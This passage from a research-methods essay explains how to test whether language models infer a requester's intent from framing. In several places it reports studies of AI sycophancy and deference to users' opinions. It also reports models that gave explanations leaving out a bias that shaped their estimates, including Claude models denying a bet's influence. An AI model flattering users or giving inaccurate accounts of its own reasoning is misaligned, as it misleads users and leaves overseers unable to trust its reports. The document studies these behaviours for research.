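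The outbreak problem is a weaker test because it is unclear how much a change of speaker should matter there. Experimenters should first confirm that the method works on attribute framing.

### Whether an opponent just makes the model cautious

Mentioning an opponent could change a model's answers without changing what it infers from the frame. The model might respond more cautiously to the whole request, refuse to answer, or choose the safest option regardless of wording. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model assessed how far to trust people's reports. Adding that their reports "are not always accurate" lowered average trust only from 0.83 to 0.77, but the rate at which the model declined to give any assessment rose from 13% to 37% for people described as white and from 34% to 72% for people described as Black. Other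 models reacted differently.

In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models had to judge whether a source had started lying or the world had changed. Telling them that both were about equally common did not make them more open to the explanation that the world had changed, possibly because even a neutral mention of lying made it more salient.

Signal detection theory, a method for separating sensitivity from a general tendency to answer one way, can help here. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used it to study seven models under pressure from users. They compared how often a model gave in when the user was right, $H$, with how often it gave in when the user was wrong, $F$:

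$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two cases apart, and $c$ measures its general reluctance to concede. Instructing the models to change answers only on verifiable evidence mostly changed this reluctance, and improved discrimination in only one model. A warning about an opponent could easily have the same effect.

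For framing, $H$ and $F$ are the rates of safe choices under gain and loss wording. Like a difference in log-odds, $d'$ can stay the same when caution shrinks the shift in percentage points. If a model's rates were 90% and 50% with a helpful speaker and 96% and 68% with an opponent, $d'$ would be 1.28 in both cases. If the rates with the opponent were instead 70% and 65%, $d'$ would fall to 0.14, so the model would be much less sensitive to the frame. Refusals need a separate count, and rates of exactly 0% or 100% need a small correction because $z$ is infinite there.

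This calculation can't distinguish a fall in $d'$ caused by distrust of the wording from one caused by less attention to the whole description. To separate them, the experimenter can compare two prompts. In one, the opponent writes the description. In the other, an independent doctor writes it and the opponent has to pass it on unchanged. Both prompts mention the same hostile person, so general caution should affect them about equally. If the framing shift falls only when the opponent chose the wording, intent inference is the better explanation.

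Another version can give both rates, "85% survive and 15% die", which leaves no choice of frame to interpret. Any change the opponent causes in those answers directly measures caution. The experimenter can also describe an opponent who always picks the misleading frame. Caution could shrink the framing shift but would not readily reverse it.

A shift that stays the same with every speaker is harder to interpret. The model may not have inferred anything from the wording, or it may have recognised the opponent's motive but failed to act on it. Robinson and colleagues found a similar failure in models that followed advice they could identify as harmful.

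## Asking the model what it inferred about the requester

When a framing shift stays the same regardless of who chose the wording, an experimenter can ask the model what it inferred about the requester. This question is easy to add, but the reply is hard to interpret because a model can report an inference that didn't affect its answer or omit one that did.

### Before, after or in a separate conversation

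Suppose a manager asks a model whether to renew funding for a team that "failed in 20 of its 50 projects". Before the model gives its advice, the experimenter could ask, "How likely is it that the person writing this wants to renew the funding?" But the model's answer could then affect its advice, because everything a model writes depends on the text before it. The model might follow its guess about the manager's wishes, or correct for the guess's influence, as some people may have done in the maths experiment by Holmes and colleagues. Comparing the framing shift with and without the question shows how much the question changes it. Asking an unrelated question instead, such as which industry the team probably works in, shows whether any extra question would have had the same effect.

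The experimenter could instead ask afterwards, "When you gave that advice, what did you think the manager wanted?" This can't change the advice, but the model may make up its answer. The advice is now part of the conversation, so the model can see that it recommended ending the funding and conclude that the manager must have sounded doubtful. Some chatbots also discard a model's reasoning once it has answered, so the model can't look up what it was thinking.

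People's views after the fact are ambiguous in a similar way. The 2025 article by McKenzie and colleagues reports an experiment in which participants read ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% rated it differently under the two descriptions. These participants averaged 6.4 on an 11-point scale of how reasonable it is to treat the descriptions differently, while those who gave matching ratings averaged 3.3. Some may have given different ratings because they thought it reasonable to do so, and others may have called it reasonable because they had just done it.

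With a model, the experimenter can test for this by editing the transcript to show the opposite advice, then asking the same question. If the model now reports that the manager sounded keen, it is inferring the manager's attitude from the advice. Some change would be sensible, because past advice is evidence of whatever led to it, but a complete reversal would mean that the manager's wording contributes almost nothing to the report.

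The remaining option is to start a new conversation with the same framed request and ask only for the inference, so that neither reply can affect the other. But when the model is asked only for the inference, its answer may reflect clues about the manager that it would not use when giving advice. The experimenter also can't match a particular piece of advice with the inference behind it, and can only compare the average advice under each frame with the average inference. A separate conversation is still probably the best default, with the other two placements as checks.

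The question can also suggest the answer. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) describes how McKenzie and Nelson asked people what a glass had held earlier. Their question began "Given how Mary chose to describe the glass", so people could tell that Mary's wording was a clue. A model given this question will probably find a clue in her wording. Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank questions were less leading because they did not present the price as a clue.

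Fisher also points out that, strictly speaking, a listener learns only what the speaker believes. The experimenter should therefore ask the model separately how likely it is that the manager thinks the team is good and how likely it is that the team is good. If a frame changes only the first estimate, the model has inferred something about the manager's opinion but not about the team's quality.

### Why a matching inference is not enough

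In a hypothetical experiment, a model recommends renewal in 75% of runs when the team "succeeded in 30 of its 50 projects" and in 50% when it "failed in 20". It also estimates the chance that the manager wants renewal at 80% under the first wording and 30% under the second. These results suggest but do not establish that the wording changed the inference and the inference changed the advice.

Statisticians call the middle link in such a chain a mediator. The usual analysis splits the total shift into a part that passes through the mediator and a part that doesn't:

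$$\text{total shift} = a \times b + c$$

Here $a$ is how much the frame changes the stated belief, $b$ is how much the advice changes with each point of belief when the frame stays the same, and $c$ is the rest of the frame's effect on the advice. In the example, $a$ is 50 points. Suppose that, among runs with the same frame, the rate of recommending renewal rises by 4 points for every 10 points of belief, so $b$ is 0.4. The analysis would then attribute 20 of the 25 points to the inference.

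The estimate of $a$ is sound because the experimenter assigned the frames at random, but the estimate of $b$ is not, since the model's beliefs were not assigned. The model may have favored renewal first and then attributed the same view to the manager. Or random differences between runs may have made some replies more pessimistic about both the manager and the team, without either judgment affecting the other. In both cases, the analysis would still attribute 20 points to the inference, and more runs would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

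In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) suggest measuring how the context affects beliefs and how beliefs affect preferences, then checking whether the two effects together match the effect of the context on choices. To measure the effect of beliefs on preferences properly, the experimenter has to set the belief.

### Giving one group's inferences to another

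In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017), Leong, McKenzie, Sher and Müller-Trede asked people what they inferred from a frame. One group read about a basketball player's record in terms of either shots made or shots missed, then estimated how well a typical player shoots. People who read about shots made gave lower estimates. In a yoked design, each member of a second group received the estimate of one member of the first group.

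Each person in the second group read a full description of the same player, not a one-sided one, with one estimate from the first group as background information, and then rated the player. The ratings were higher when the estimate came from someone who had read about shots made. This makes sense because a player who makes 40% of his shots looks good if the typical player makes 35% and poor if the typical player makes 50%.

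The experiment shows that the inference is enough to produce a framing effect, but not that it produces all of the usual effect. The pleasant sound of "made" could also contribute to the usual effect. In addition, the second group received as background what the first group had only guessed, so its members may have given the number more weight than an ordinary listener gives a guess.

Someone who already knows how well players usually shoot has little reason to guess it from the wording. Leong reports that in the second experiment, participants who knew more about basketball showed a smaller framing effect when judging a basketball player, but not when judging a medical treatment. The medical result makes it less likely that basketball experts resist framing in general.

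The researchers measured people's knowledge instead of assigning it, so experts may differ from non-experts in some other way, for example by automatically turning "missed 60%" into "made 40%". The 2018 article by McKenzie and colleagues therefore goes slightly too far in describing this as evidence that blocking the inferences weakens the effect. The abstract of the original paper says more cautiously that blocking such inferences "may" block framing effects.

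An experimenter can tell a model the typical value in half the prompts. If the shift comes from the model guessing that value, the shift should be smaller when the prompt states it. It should also be larger for an invented measure than for basketball, since a model has probably read a lot about shooting averages. Even when told the average, the model could still infer the speaker's opinion of the player.

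The yoked design also works well for models. In one set of conversations, the model reads the manager's framed request and gives only a probability that the manager wants renewal. In a second set, it reads that the team succeeded in 30 projects and failed in 20, along with one of those probabilities, and gives its advice. Only the number should pass between the conversations, because a written explanation might include the word "failed". As a control, the experimenter can shuffle the numbers so they no longer depend on the original frame, which should remove the shift in advice.

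Suppose that in the second set, the model recommends renewal in 68% of runs when it reads that there is an 80% chance the manager wants it, and in 60% when it reads that the chance is 30%. The inference then shifts the recommendation rate by 8 points, far less than the 20 that the mediation analysis attributed to it.

Crossing the frames with the inferences would be a stricter test. Some prompts would combine "failed in 20" with the 80% figure, and others "succeeded in 30" with the 30% figure. If the advice changes with the number regardless of the wording, the inference probably accounts for most of the framing effect. If the advice changes with the wording, either something else causes the effect or the stated number didn't change the model's inference.

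### The shift that a model's own beliefs would justify

Bayes' rule can show whether a model's conclusion about the requester is consistent with its other beliefs. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule to study sycophancy. Models predicted how a conversation would end, judged whether an action was moral, and judged whether an action would be acceptable in a particular culture. In the last task, the outcome $X$ is that people would find the action acceptable, and the evidence $E$ is the country where it takes place.

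Atwell and colleagues asked each model for its prior probability of the outcome, $P(X)$, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome is true, $P(E \mid X)$, and if it is false, $P(E \mid \neg X)$. They used Bayes' rule to calculate $P^*(X \mid E)$, the probability the model should assign to the outcome after learning the evidence, and compared it with the probability the model stated when asked directly. This comparison doesn't require correct answers because it tests whether the model's own probabilities are consistent with each other.

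The sycophancy test used three versions of the direct question. The neutral version contained no opinion, the third-party version added that a named person believed $X$, and the user version changed this to "I believe". The table gives the resulting changes in log-odds when models stated one probability at temperature 0. A rise of 1.16 would take a probability from 50% to 76%, and a rise of 0.07 would take it to 52%.

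| Model | Neutral to third party | Third party to user | Neutral to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The first two columns don't always add up to the third, presumably because the averages cover slightly different cases. Every model moved further toward an opinion when it was the user's, and Atwell and colleagues count this extra movement as sycophancy. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the total movement happened regardless of whose opinion it was.

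The third-party version is a useful control, but using it assumes that a user's opinion deserves no more weight than a stranger's. A user who asks how a conversation will end may have taken part in it. A model that allowed for this would look sycophantic even if it weighed the evidence sensibly. When Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, the user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the third party's influence rose from −0.04 to 0.66. A model can therefore show little difference between the user and a third party because it defers to both.

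Atwell and colleagues also measured whether opinions moved the models further from $P^*$, and report that they did when a model's estimate was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further. That result is true by arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must increase its error. Their calculation of $P^*$ also leaves out the user's opinion, so it can't show how much weight the opinion deserved.

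For framing, the experimenter should treat the frame as the evidence. Let $X$ be that the manager wants renewal. Suppose that, after reading both the successes and the failures, the model puts the chance of this at 60%. It also says that a manager who wants renewal would mention successes 80% of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 30% of the time. After "succeeded in 30", the odds that the manager wants renewal should be

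$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.3} = 4$$

or a probability of 80%. After "failed in 20", the same calculation with 0.2 and 0.7 gives 30%. These match the beliefs that the model stated in the invented experiment, so its inference is consistent with its view of how managers talk. According to the yoked conversations, those beliefs would shift its advice by 8 points. Since the actual shift was 25 points, 17 would need another explanation. Even the 8 points might be a fault if the manager asked for an independent assessment.

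The neutral, third-party and user versions also work here. The neutral request gives both figures, the third-party request quotes a colleague's framed description, and the user request puts the same description in the manager's own words. A larger shift in the user version than in the third-party version would suggest that the model is favoring answers the manager would like, or treating the manager as better informed about the team than the colleague.

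Real models' numbers will rarely be this consistent. Even without any opinion in the prompt, the typical gap between a model's stated probability and $P^*$ was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 45 for Mistral. Errors of this size could hide a modest framing shift in any single case, so the experimenter needs many cases and should report the directly stated beliefs alongside the calculated ones. A model might also respond to a pattern in people's wording that it can't put into numbers, and then the shift calculated from its stated likelihoods would be too small.

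Asking models to predict their own behaviour worked worse. When Atwell and colleagues asked models how many times out of ten they would call the outcome true, the average gap in the neutral version rose from 31 points to 43. An experimenter measuring how often a model changes its advice should run the prompts instead of asking the model to guess.

### When the explanation leaves out the cause

A model's account of its reasons can be wrong even when the model gives it before the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user wanted the most accurate figure but mentioned a bet. In one version, an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. In the other version, the causes were swapped. Most models' estimates shifted somewhat between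 the two versions in the direction that helped the good cause.

Claude models often denied that the bet influenced their estimates. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was giving an honest answer. An experimenter who relied on the model's explanation would have concluded that the bet had not affected the estimate.

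Qwen models were usually more open. In one run, a Qwen model reasoned that "The user wants a 'good cause' donation" and aimed for a number above the threshold. Betley and colleagues attribute such shifts to the models' own values, but this sentence describes an inference about the requester. The model's own values may have favoured the donation, and the model may have attributed that preference to the user. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the user say they would prefer the money to go to the other cause. If the estimates still favoured the good cause, the model's own values would be the better explanation.

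Similar omissions appeared in more ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. Claude models' explanations often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimates. Betley and colleagues therefore classified explanations by whether they acknowledged a bias, mentioned a possible one, didn't mention one or denied it. The same categories would suit explanations of framing shifts, because an explanation can mention a negative tone without acknowledging that it changed the advice.

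Earlier tests of whether models explain themselves accurately usually planted a hint, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model acknowledged using it. Betley and colleagues note that these tests are often less informative about recent models, which tend to ignore the hints. When a model ignores a hint, there is no influence for it to acknowledge. Likewise, a model's statement that the wording didn't matter is worth checking only where repeated runs have found a framing shift. A model that has seen only one frame also can't observe how it would have answered under the other, so even a sincere denial that the wording mattered is a guess.

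### Looking for the inference inside the model

With an open model, researchers can look for an inference without relying on what the model reports. Wu and Shi (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 4 12B in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. The model read about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. It then rated four possible motives for the doctor's response: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague.

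Wu and Shi trained a probe for each motive. A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a score. The training texts described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that gave the person a different motive. They then applied the probes just before the model gave its rating. They put the scores and ratings on a common scale, where 1 was the level for texts that stated the motive and 0 the level for texts that stated an opposing motive.

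When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the model's internal score for a wish to harm was 0.10 and its stated rating was −0.02. That difference could be due to chance, so the model did not seem to be hiding a suspicion. But it rated duty at 1.18 against an internal score of 0.69, and concern for others at 0.79 against 0.05. Wu and Shi conclude that the model reported more virtue than it represented internally.

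The evidence on hidden malice is stronger than the evidence on exaggerated virtue. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the doctor a grudge, the probe's score and the rating for a wish to harm both rose by about 0.2, so the malice probe can detect a motive that the text only implies. The self-interest probe was less reliable. A sentence about the two doctors competing for a job raised the rating by 0.50 but the score by only 0.03. Even when the text stated that the doctor was acting for his career, the rating was about half a point or more above the score. A rating can therefore exceed a score because the probe misses something, which could also explain some of the apparent exaggeration of duty and concern.

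Wu and Shi also changed the model's internal activity directly, a technique known as steering. Steering toward a wish to harm raised the ratings for that motive smoothly, which suggests that the model uses something along that direction when it answers. But it also raised the ratings for self-interest. The rating for duty barely moved under most levels of steering against it, then fell steeply under the strongest ones.

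Wu and Shi's free-text test suggests that open questions may miss some of a model's inferences. When Gemma completed a sentence about why an employee had responded to misconduct as he did, it named a wish to harm in at most 1% of completions. That rose to between 55% and 93% when Wu and Shi added a sentence about a grudge. Similarly, a model might not mention that a requester wants to hear bad news about a team when asked an open question, yet give this a high probability when a question names it. The experimenter should therefore ask both open and specific questions, and include unflattering motives among the specific ones.

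These motives belonged to a character in a story, and a model may represent the person it is talking to differently. To study the requester, researchers could train a probe on messages about many kinds of teams, in which managers say outright that they do or don't want to renew a team's funding. They could then apply the probe to the framed requests just before the model gives its advice. If the probe's score changed with the frame but the model's answer was that it had inferred nothing, the model probably made an inference that was missing from its answer.

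Steering could then show whether the inference affects the advice. Researchers would give the model the "failed" wording, steer it toward treating the manager as keen on renewal, and check whether its advice moved toward the advice it gives under the "succeeded" wording. Steering toward an unrelated trait of the manager, such as age, would be a better control than a random change of the same size, which Wu and Shi found destroyed the model's output. Researchers would also need to check that steering didn't change the model's assessment of the team, since that alone could change its advice.

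## Comparing the model's shift with human listeners' inferences

Even if steering showed that an inference about the manager changed a model's advice, it might be an inference that no sensible listener would draw. Comparing the model with people can help check this, but two human benchmarks are easy to confuse. The first is how far people's own choices shift between two frames, and the second is what they conclude about the speaker or the situation from each frame.

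### Human choices and human inferences

Most published comparisons use choices, which can shift for several reasons. If prospect theory explains people's choices in the outbreak problem, their ranking of the options depends on a reference point. A model with the same shift might rank the options that way too, or it might be inferring something about the requester. People can also infer something from the wording and reject it, so their choices may understate what the wording conveyed.

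Listeners' inferences are a better test of intent inference because they vary between items. People infer a good deal about a manager's opinion from hearing that a team "failed in 20 of its 50 projects", but almost nothing from hearing that it has "a dozen members" instead of "12 members". If a model's advice shifts because of what the wording conveys, it should shift much more with the first wording than with the second, a difference that noise gives no reason to expect.

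### Speakers, listeners and choosers

The full design uses one set of items, perhaps 100, for three tasks. Speakers learn the facts and choose a frame. For example, half learn that a team has done better than is usual at its company and half that it has done worse, and all then choose how to frame the same record of 30 successes in 50 projects. Listeners read one of the two frames and estimate the probability that the team has done better than usual. Choosers read one frame and decide whether to renew the team's funding. Different people do each task, and the model does all three in separate conversations.

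The speaker task extends McKenzie and Nelson's cup experiment to the kinds of requests that models receive. Applying Bayes' rule to the speakers' choices gives the probability that a listener should infer, which can be compared with the probability that listeners actually infer, as shown by their answers.

The model should also do the speaker task, because it may interpret wording differently from how it uses it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports systematic differences between how models judge and produce language, on tasks such as handling false presuppositions. For example, a model might write "succeeded" mainly when describing good teams, yet not infer that a team is good when a manager uses the word.

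Some items should use a pleasant word to convey bad news. If someone describes a bucket under a leaking roof as "half full", the water has probably been rising, but if they describe it as "half empty", someone has probably tipped some out. A model that infers this should be more likely to recommend an emergency roofer after "half full", while a model that responds only to the pleasant sound of "full" should be less likely to. Without such items, both explanations would predict nearly the same results.

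### What the results would mean

For item $i$, let $h_i$ be the difference between the listeners' average estimates under the two frames, and $c_i$ the model's framing shift in the choice task. The experimenter fits a line across the items:

$$c_i = a + b\,h_i + e_i$$

The slope $b$ is how much the model's choices shift for each point of human inference. The intercept $a$ is the expected shift for frames from which people infer nothing, and $e_i$ is the part of the shift that the line doesn't explain. The correlation between $h_i$ and $c_i$ measures how closely the two vary together, and a count of matching signs shows how often they agree in direction.

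If the model infers as much as people do, the slope should be about 0.16 rather than 1, because in the earlier yoked example a 50-point difference in belief about the manager moved the advice by 8 points. A slope of 0.5 would suggest that the model infers more than people do, or that the informative wordings also affect it in some other way. The model's answers in the listener task help distinguish these two explanations.

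| Pattern across items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model's inferences and choices both follow the listeners' inferences, with an intercept near zero | Intent inference produces most of the shift |
| Both follow the listeners' inferences, but the intercept is well above zero | Intent inference plus another cause |
| The choices follow the listeners' inferences, but the model's stated inferences don't | An inference the model doesn't report, or a learned association |
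| The stated inferences follow the listeners' inferences, but the choices don't | The model draws the inference, but something else moves its choices |
| The choices follow the pleasantness of the words, even where the listeners' inferences point the other way | Association with the words |

The number of items limits how precisely the correlation can be estimated. With 20 items, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 100 items, the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. Running each prompt more often makes each $c_i$ more precise but doesn't add items. Noise in either measure also lowers the observed correlation. If the reliabilities of the two sets of shifts are 0.7 and 0.8, even a perfect relationship will produce an observed correlation of about $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.8} = 0.75$.

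A straight line may also fit the data poorly. Sher and McKenzie's speaker data for the outbreak problem imply that a listener should put the chance that the speaker favours the certain programme at 63% after "saved" and 27% after "die". A model that always recommends whatever the speaker probably favours would switch its recommendation between the two wordings, because the figures lie on either side of 50%. It would not switch if the figures were 60% and 96%, although the difference is also 36 points. The experimenter should therefore plot the items as well as fit the line.

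### Whether better listeners show larger shifts

If inference causes framing effects, people who are better at inferring what a speaker's wording implies should show larger ones. Holmes and colleagues tested this with 1,593 people, using the sentences that say one group does "just as well" as another at maths. Their test of implied meaning was about two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans, who had performed equally well at skills such as running. In four speaker questions, participants read which group a journalist privately believed was better and said which sentence he would write. In four listener questions, they read a journalist's sentence and said which group she thought was better.

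In the first experiment, people who judged the group treated as the standard to be naturally better at maths averaged 80% on this test, compared with 70% for those who chose the other group. In the second, the averages were 83% and 75%. The speaker and listener questions each predicted people's judgments separately in the first experiment, so the result is less likely to reflect only the similarity between the listener questions and the maths question.

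These results support inference as a cause of the framing effect, though the differences are modest and the experiments did not manipulate people's skill at reading implied meaning. People may also have chosen the standard group because of what they already believed about it. In the second experiment, people who named the comparison sentences as an influence scored higher on the test than those who didn't (82% against 72%), but they did not show larger framing effects. They may have drawn the inference and then discounted it, and a model with a low slope could be doing the same.

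Researchers could repeat this test across models. If models with higher scores shifted more on new items, inference would be a plausible cause of the shift, although more capable models may differ in other ways.

### Comparisons with people's choices

Ge and colleagues gave 360 Americans the same choices between gambles that they gave 20 models. They report that people, like the reasoning models, were much less sensitive to gain and loss framing than the conversational models. But the gain and loss versions describe different outcomes, so a listener can't infer anything from a speaker's choice between them. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain gain of $3,500, and the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500.

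Their measure of consistency also makes the human result hard to interpret. If $p_G$ and $p_L$ are the rates of choosing the same option in the gain and loss versions, it averages

$$1 - \left|\,p_G - (1 - p_L)\,\right|$$

A model that maximises its average payoff takes the gamble in the gain version and the certain loss in the loss version, which gives it a perfect consistency score of 1. A person who takes the certain gain but gambles to avoid the loss also scores 1, although this is the pattern prospect theory predicts. A group that splits evenly in both versions scores 1 too. People's choices were much less decisive than the models', so their high consistency may partly reflect choice rates near 50%.

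Among the seven best-known models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or above with those of an ideal payoff maximiser, while people's correlated at 0.14. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest of these models to people, at 0.42. So the reasoning models were consistent because they calculated payoffs, and their resemblance to people on the framing measure is weak evidence of how either group interprets a speaker.

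A study of nudges shows why a model's shift isn't necessarily worse for being larger than people's. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game from an earlier experiment with people. Players choose among baskets of prizes and can pay to see what is inside. When one basket was the default, the rate at which people chose it rose from 51% to 88%. For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini, the rate reached about 100%.

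But the default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was usually a good idea. With the default, the three models earned about 180 points per game and people earned 175, a difference that could be due to chance. In other games, the program suggested a randomly chosen basket before play began and showed the player the highest count of any one prize in it. People chose that basket 37% of the time and the models 62% to 99% of the time. Following these suggestions probably lowered the models' scores. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned about 171 points, as much as people did. With suggestions, people still earned 172, but every model earned less than 160.

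Compared with people, the models were oversensitive in both cases. Cherep and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible cause. Asking people and models how good they expected the default or suggested basket to be would distinguish a reasonable response to a useful hint from a tendency to go along with any hint. The nudges are not equivalent frames, because they add information or change its cost. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Some models were less compliant than people when the suggestion came after a player had chosen. People took it 34% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 15% for o3-mini.

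### When the answer is "no" either way

Moral questions come closer to equivalent frames. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that, unlike people, the models favoured "no" even when the reworded question reversed its meaning. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

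Repeating the comparison with 474 more people and rewritten dilemmas gave similar results, as did everyday conflicts from an online forum. If the shift came from a tendency to please the person asking, the model would presumably say "yes" to whatever they proposed, so the shift toward "no" counts against that explanation. But a question such as "Should I stay?" might suggest that the person doubts whether they should. Human listeners could say which inference is more natural, but Cheung and colleagues measured only people's choices.

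A follow-up suggests that much of the shift doesn't depend on inference. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas with 1.35 million prompts. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. "Yes" appeared before "no" in half of each type. Another set of prompts replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

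Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 toward "no", on a scale where the largest possible magnitude is 1. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this, and its position on the page for −0.21. When letters replaced the words as answer labels, the model's preference between endorsing and rejecting the proposal was close to zero. An inference about the person asking should not depend on the answer labels, so it is unlikely to explain this bias.

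GPT-5.6 Luna showed the reverse. Without reasoning, its pull in the yes-no questions was only −0.08, but with the letters it leaned 0.42 towards endorsing whatever the question proposed. A model that treats a question as a hint about what the asker favours would behave like this, though Huang notes that the prompts expressed no user opinion and the pattern doesn't imply sycophancy. An experimenter who compared only the overall yes-no shift with people's would have judged GPT-5.6 Luna a much better match.

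### Comparisons with people's inferences

The closest existing comparison with human listeners concerns approximate numbers. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) uses an earlier experiment in which 371 people each judged a speaker in one of six everyday dialogues. In one dialogue, the speaker tells either an insurance agent or a curious friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". Across the dialogues, people rated precise speakers as more competent, especially when the situation called for precision, as an insurance claim does. The task measures what listeners infer about a speaker from a choice of words, although precise and approximate figures aren't logically equivalent.

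Given the same ratings task as people, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the direction of all ten effects that were significant in the human data. The sizes of the effects matched less well. For each effect, Mühlenbernd divided the model's difference in ratings by the human difference, then averaged how far these ratios were from 1. The average deviation was 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.54 for Claude and 1.48 for Gemini, whose effects were often two or three times as large as the human ones.

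This score treats a missing effect and a doubled one as equally wrong, so it should be read alongside the direction of the effects. A model whose ratings didn't shift at all would score 1, which is better than Gemini's 1.48. The rank correlations with people, 0.83 to 0.95, compare average ratings instead of shifts, so a model could raise its correlation just by giving high ratings to the traits people tend to rate highly.

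Mühlenbernd also told the models to list several reasons why the speaker might have chosen the wording before rating them. This reduced the average deviation to 0.31 for Claude and 0.85 for Gemini, and left GPT-4o-mini's almost unchanged. If the same instruction made a model's inferences more moderate in a framing experiment, and its choices shifted less as a result, that would be evidence that the framing effect comes from inferences about intent, unless the instruction also made the model more careful in general.

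A model can match people's judgments without matching their inferences. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with samples of 125 and 742 people. In a story similar to Wu and Shi's, a doctor either stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated the doctor's motives and moral character on six-point scales.

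In the smaller human sample, reporting the fraud raised ratings of the doctor's character by 1.23 points, and the ratings from all five models rose by 0.62 to 2.61. But people did not think a doctor who reported the fraud was more eager to help others (−0.01), while the models' ratings of this motive rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also suspected the doctor of more hostility toward the colleague (+0.66), whereas the models' ratings of hostility changed by −0.38 to +0.49.

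The motives belonged to a character rather than a requester. Respondents also rated motives and character together, so the results don't show that either rating caused the other. They do show that the listener task is necessary, because an experimenter with only the character ratings might have concluded that the models understood the doctor as people did.

A high correlation can also hide a missing effect. Across the four versions of the story, Llama 3.1 8B's character ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's. Yet it rated a doctor who stayed silent and one who went to the press almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08. A framing experiment should therefore report the individual shifts as well as the correlation.

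### Weaknesses of the human benchmark

Human listeners may read too much into a frame or miss a hint that speakers reliably give, so a model that disagrees with them may be more accurate. The speaker task provides a check because it measures how often people use each frame in each situation. If the model's inferences match the probabilities calculated from the speakers' choices better than the listeners' inferences do, its disagreement with listeners is not a fault.

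Listeners' inferences also depend on who they think is speaking. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people who hear "the tall cup" expect a shorter cup nearby, as listeners usually do. They drew this inference with an ordinary speaker, but showed no sign of it with a speaker who supposedly had a language impairment and who mislabelled objects. Studies that compare people with models should therefore give both the same description of the speaker.

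People may also write to a chatbot differently from how they talk to each other. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) notes that the evidence that listeners fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid comes from exchanges between people. Doctors typing a question to a chatbot might write "85% survive" with probability 0.6 if the new treatment is better, instead of the 0.8 in the earlier example, and still 0.5 if it isn't. The two frames should then lead to beliefs of 55% and 44% that the new treatment is better, a difference of 10 points instead of 33. In that case, a model that matched listeners in ordinary conversation would infer far too much from the prompt. The speakers in the experiment should therefore write requests that they expect a model to answer.

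A model could also copy the human pattern without inferring anything. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. If a model leaned toward criticism after "missed 60%" only for this reason, its shifts would still correlate with listeners' inferences across many familiar items. But copying doesn't explain every shift. In the last study by Cheung and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed the bias toward "no" and the version without chat training did not, so chat training probably introduced it.

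New items make copying harder, but a model could still apply a familiar association to an invented treatment. Changing the speaker's habits would be a more revealing test. People and models could read a dozen past reports from a clinic whose doctors quote death rates for treatments that beat the usual one and survival rates for those that don't, followed by a new report from the same clinic. Listeners who work out what the wording conveys should be more optimistic after "15% die" than after "85% survive". A model that only repeats the usual association should still be more optimistic after "85% survive". If a model does this, its agreement with people on ordinary items is weak evidence that it infers what the speaker means.

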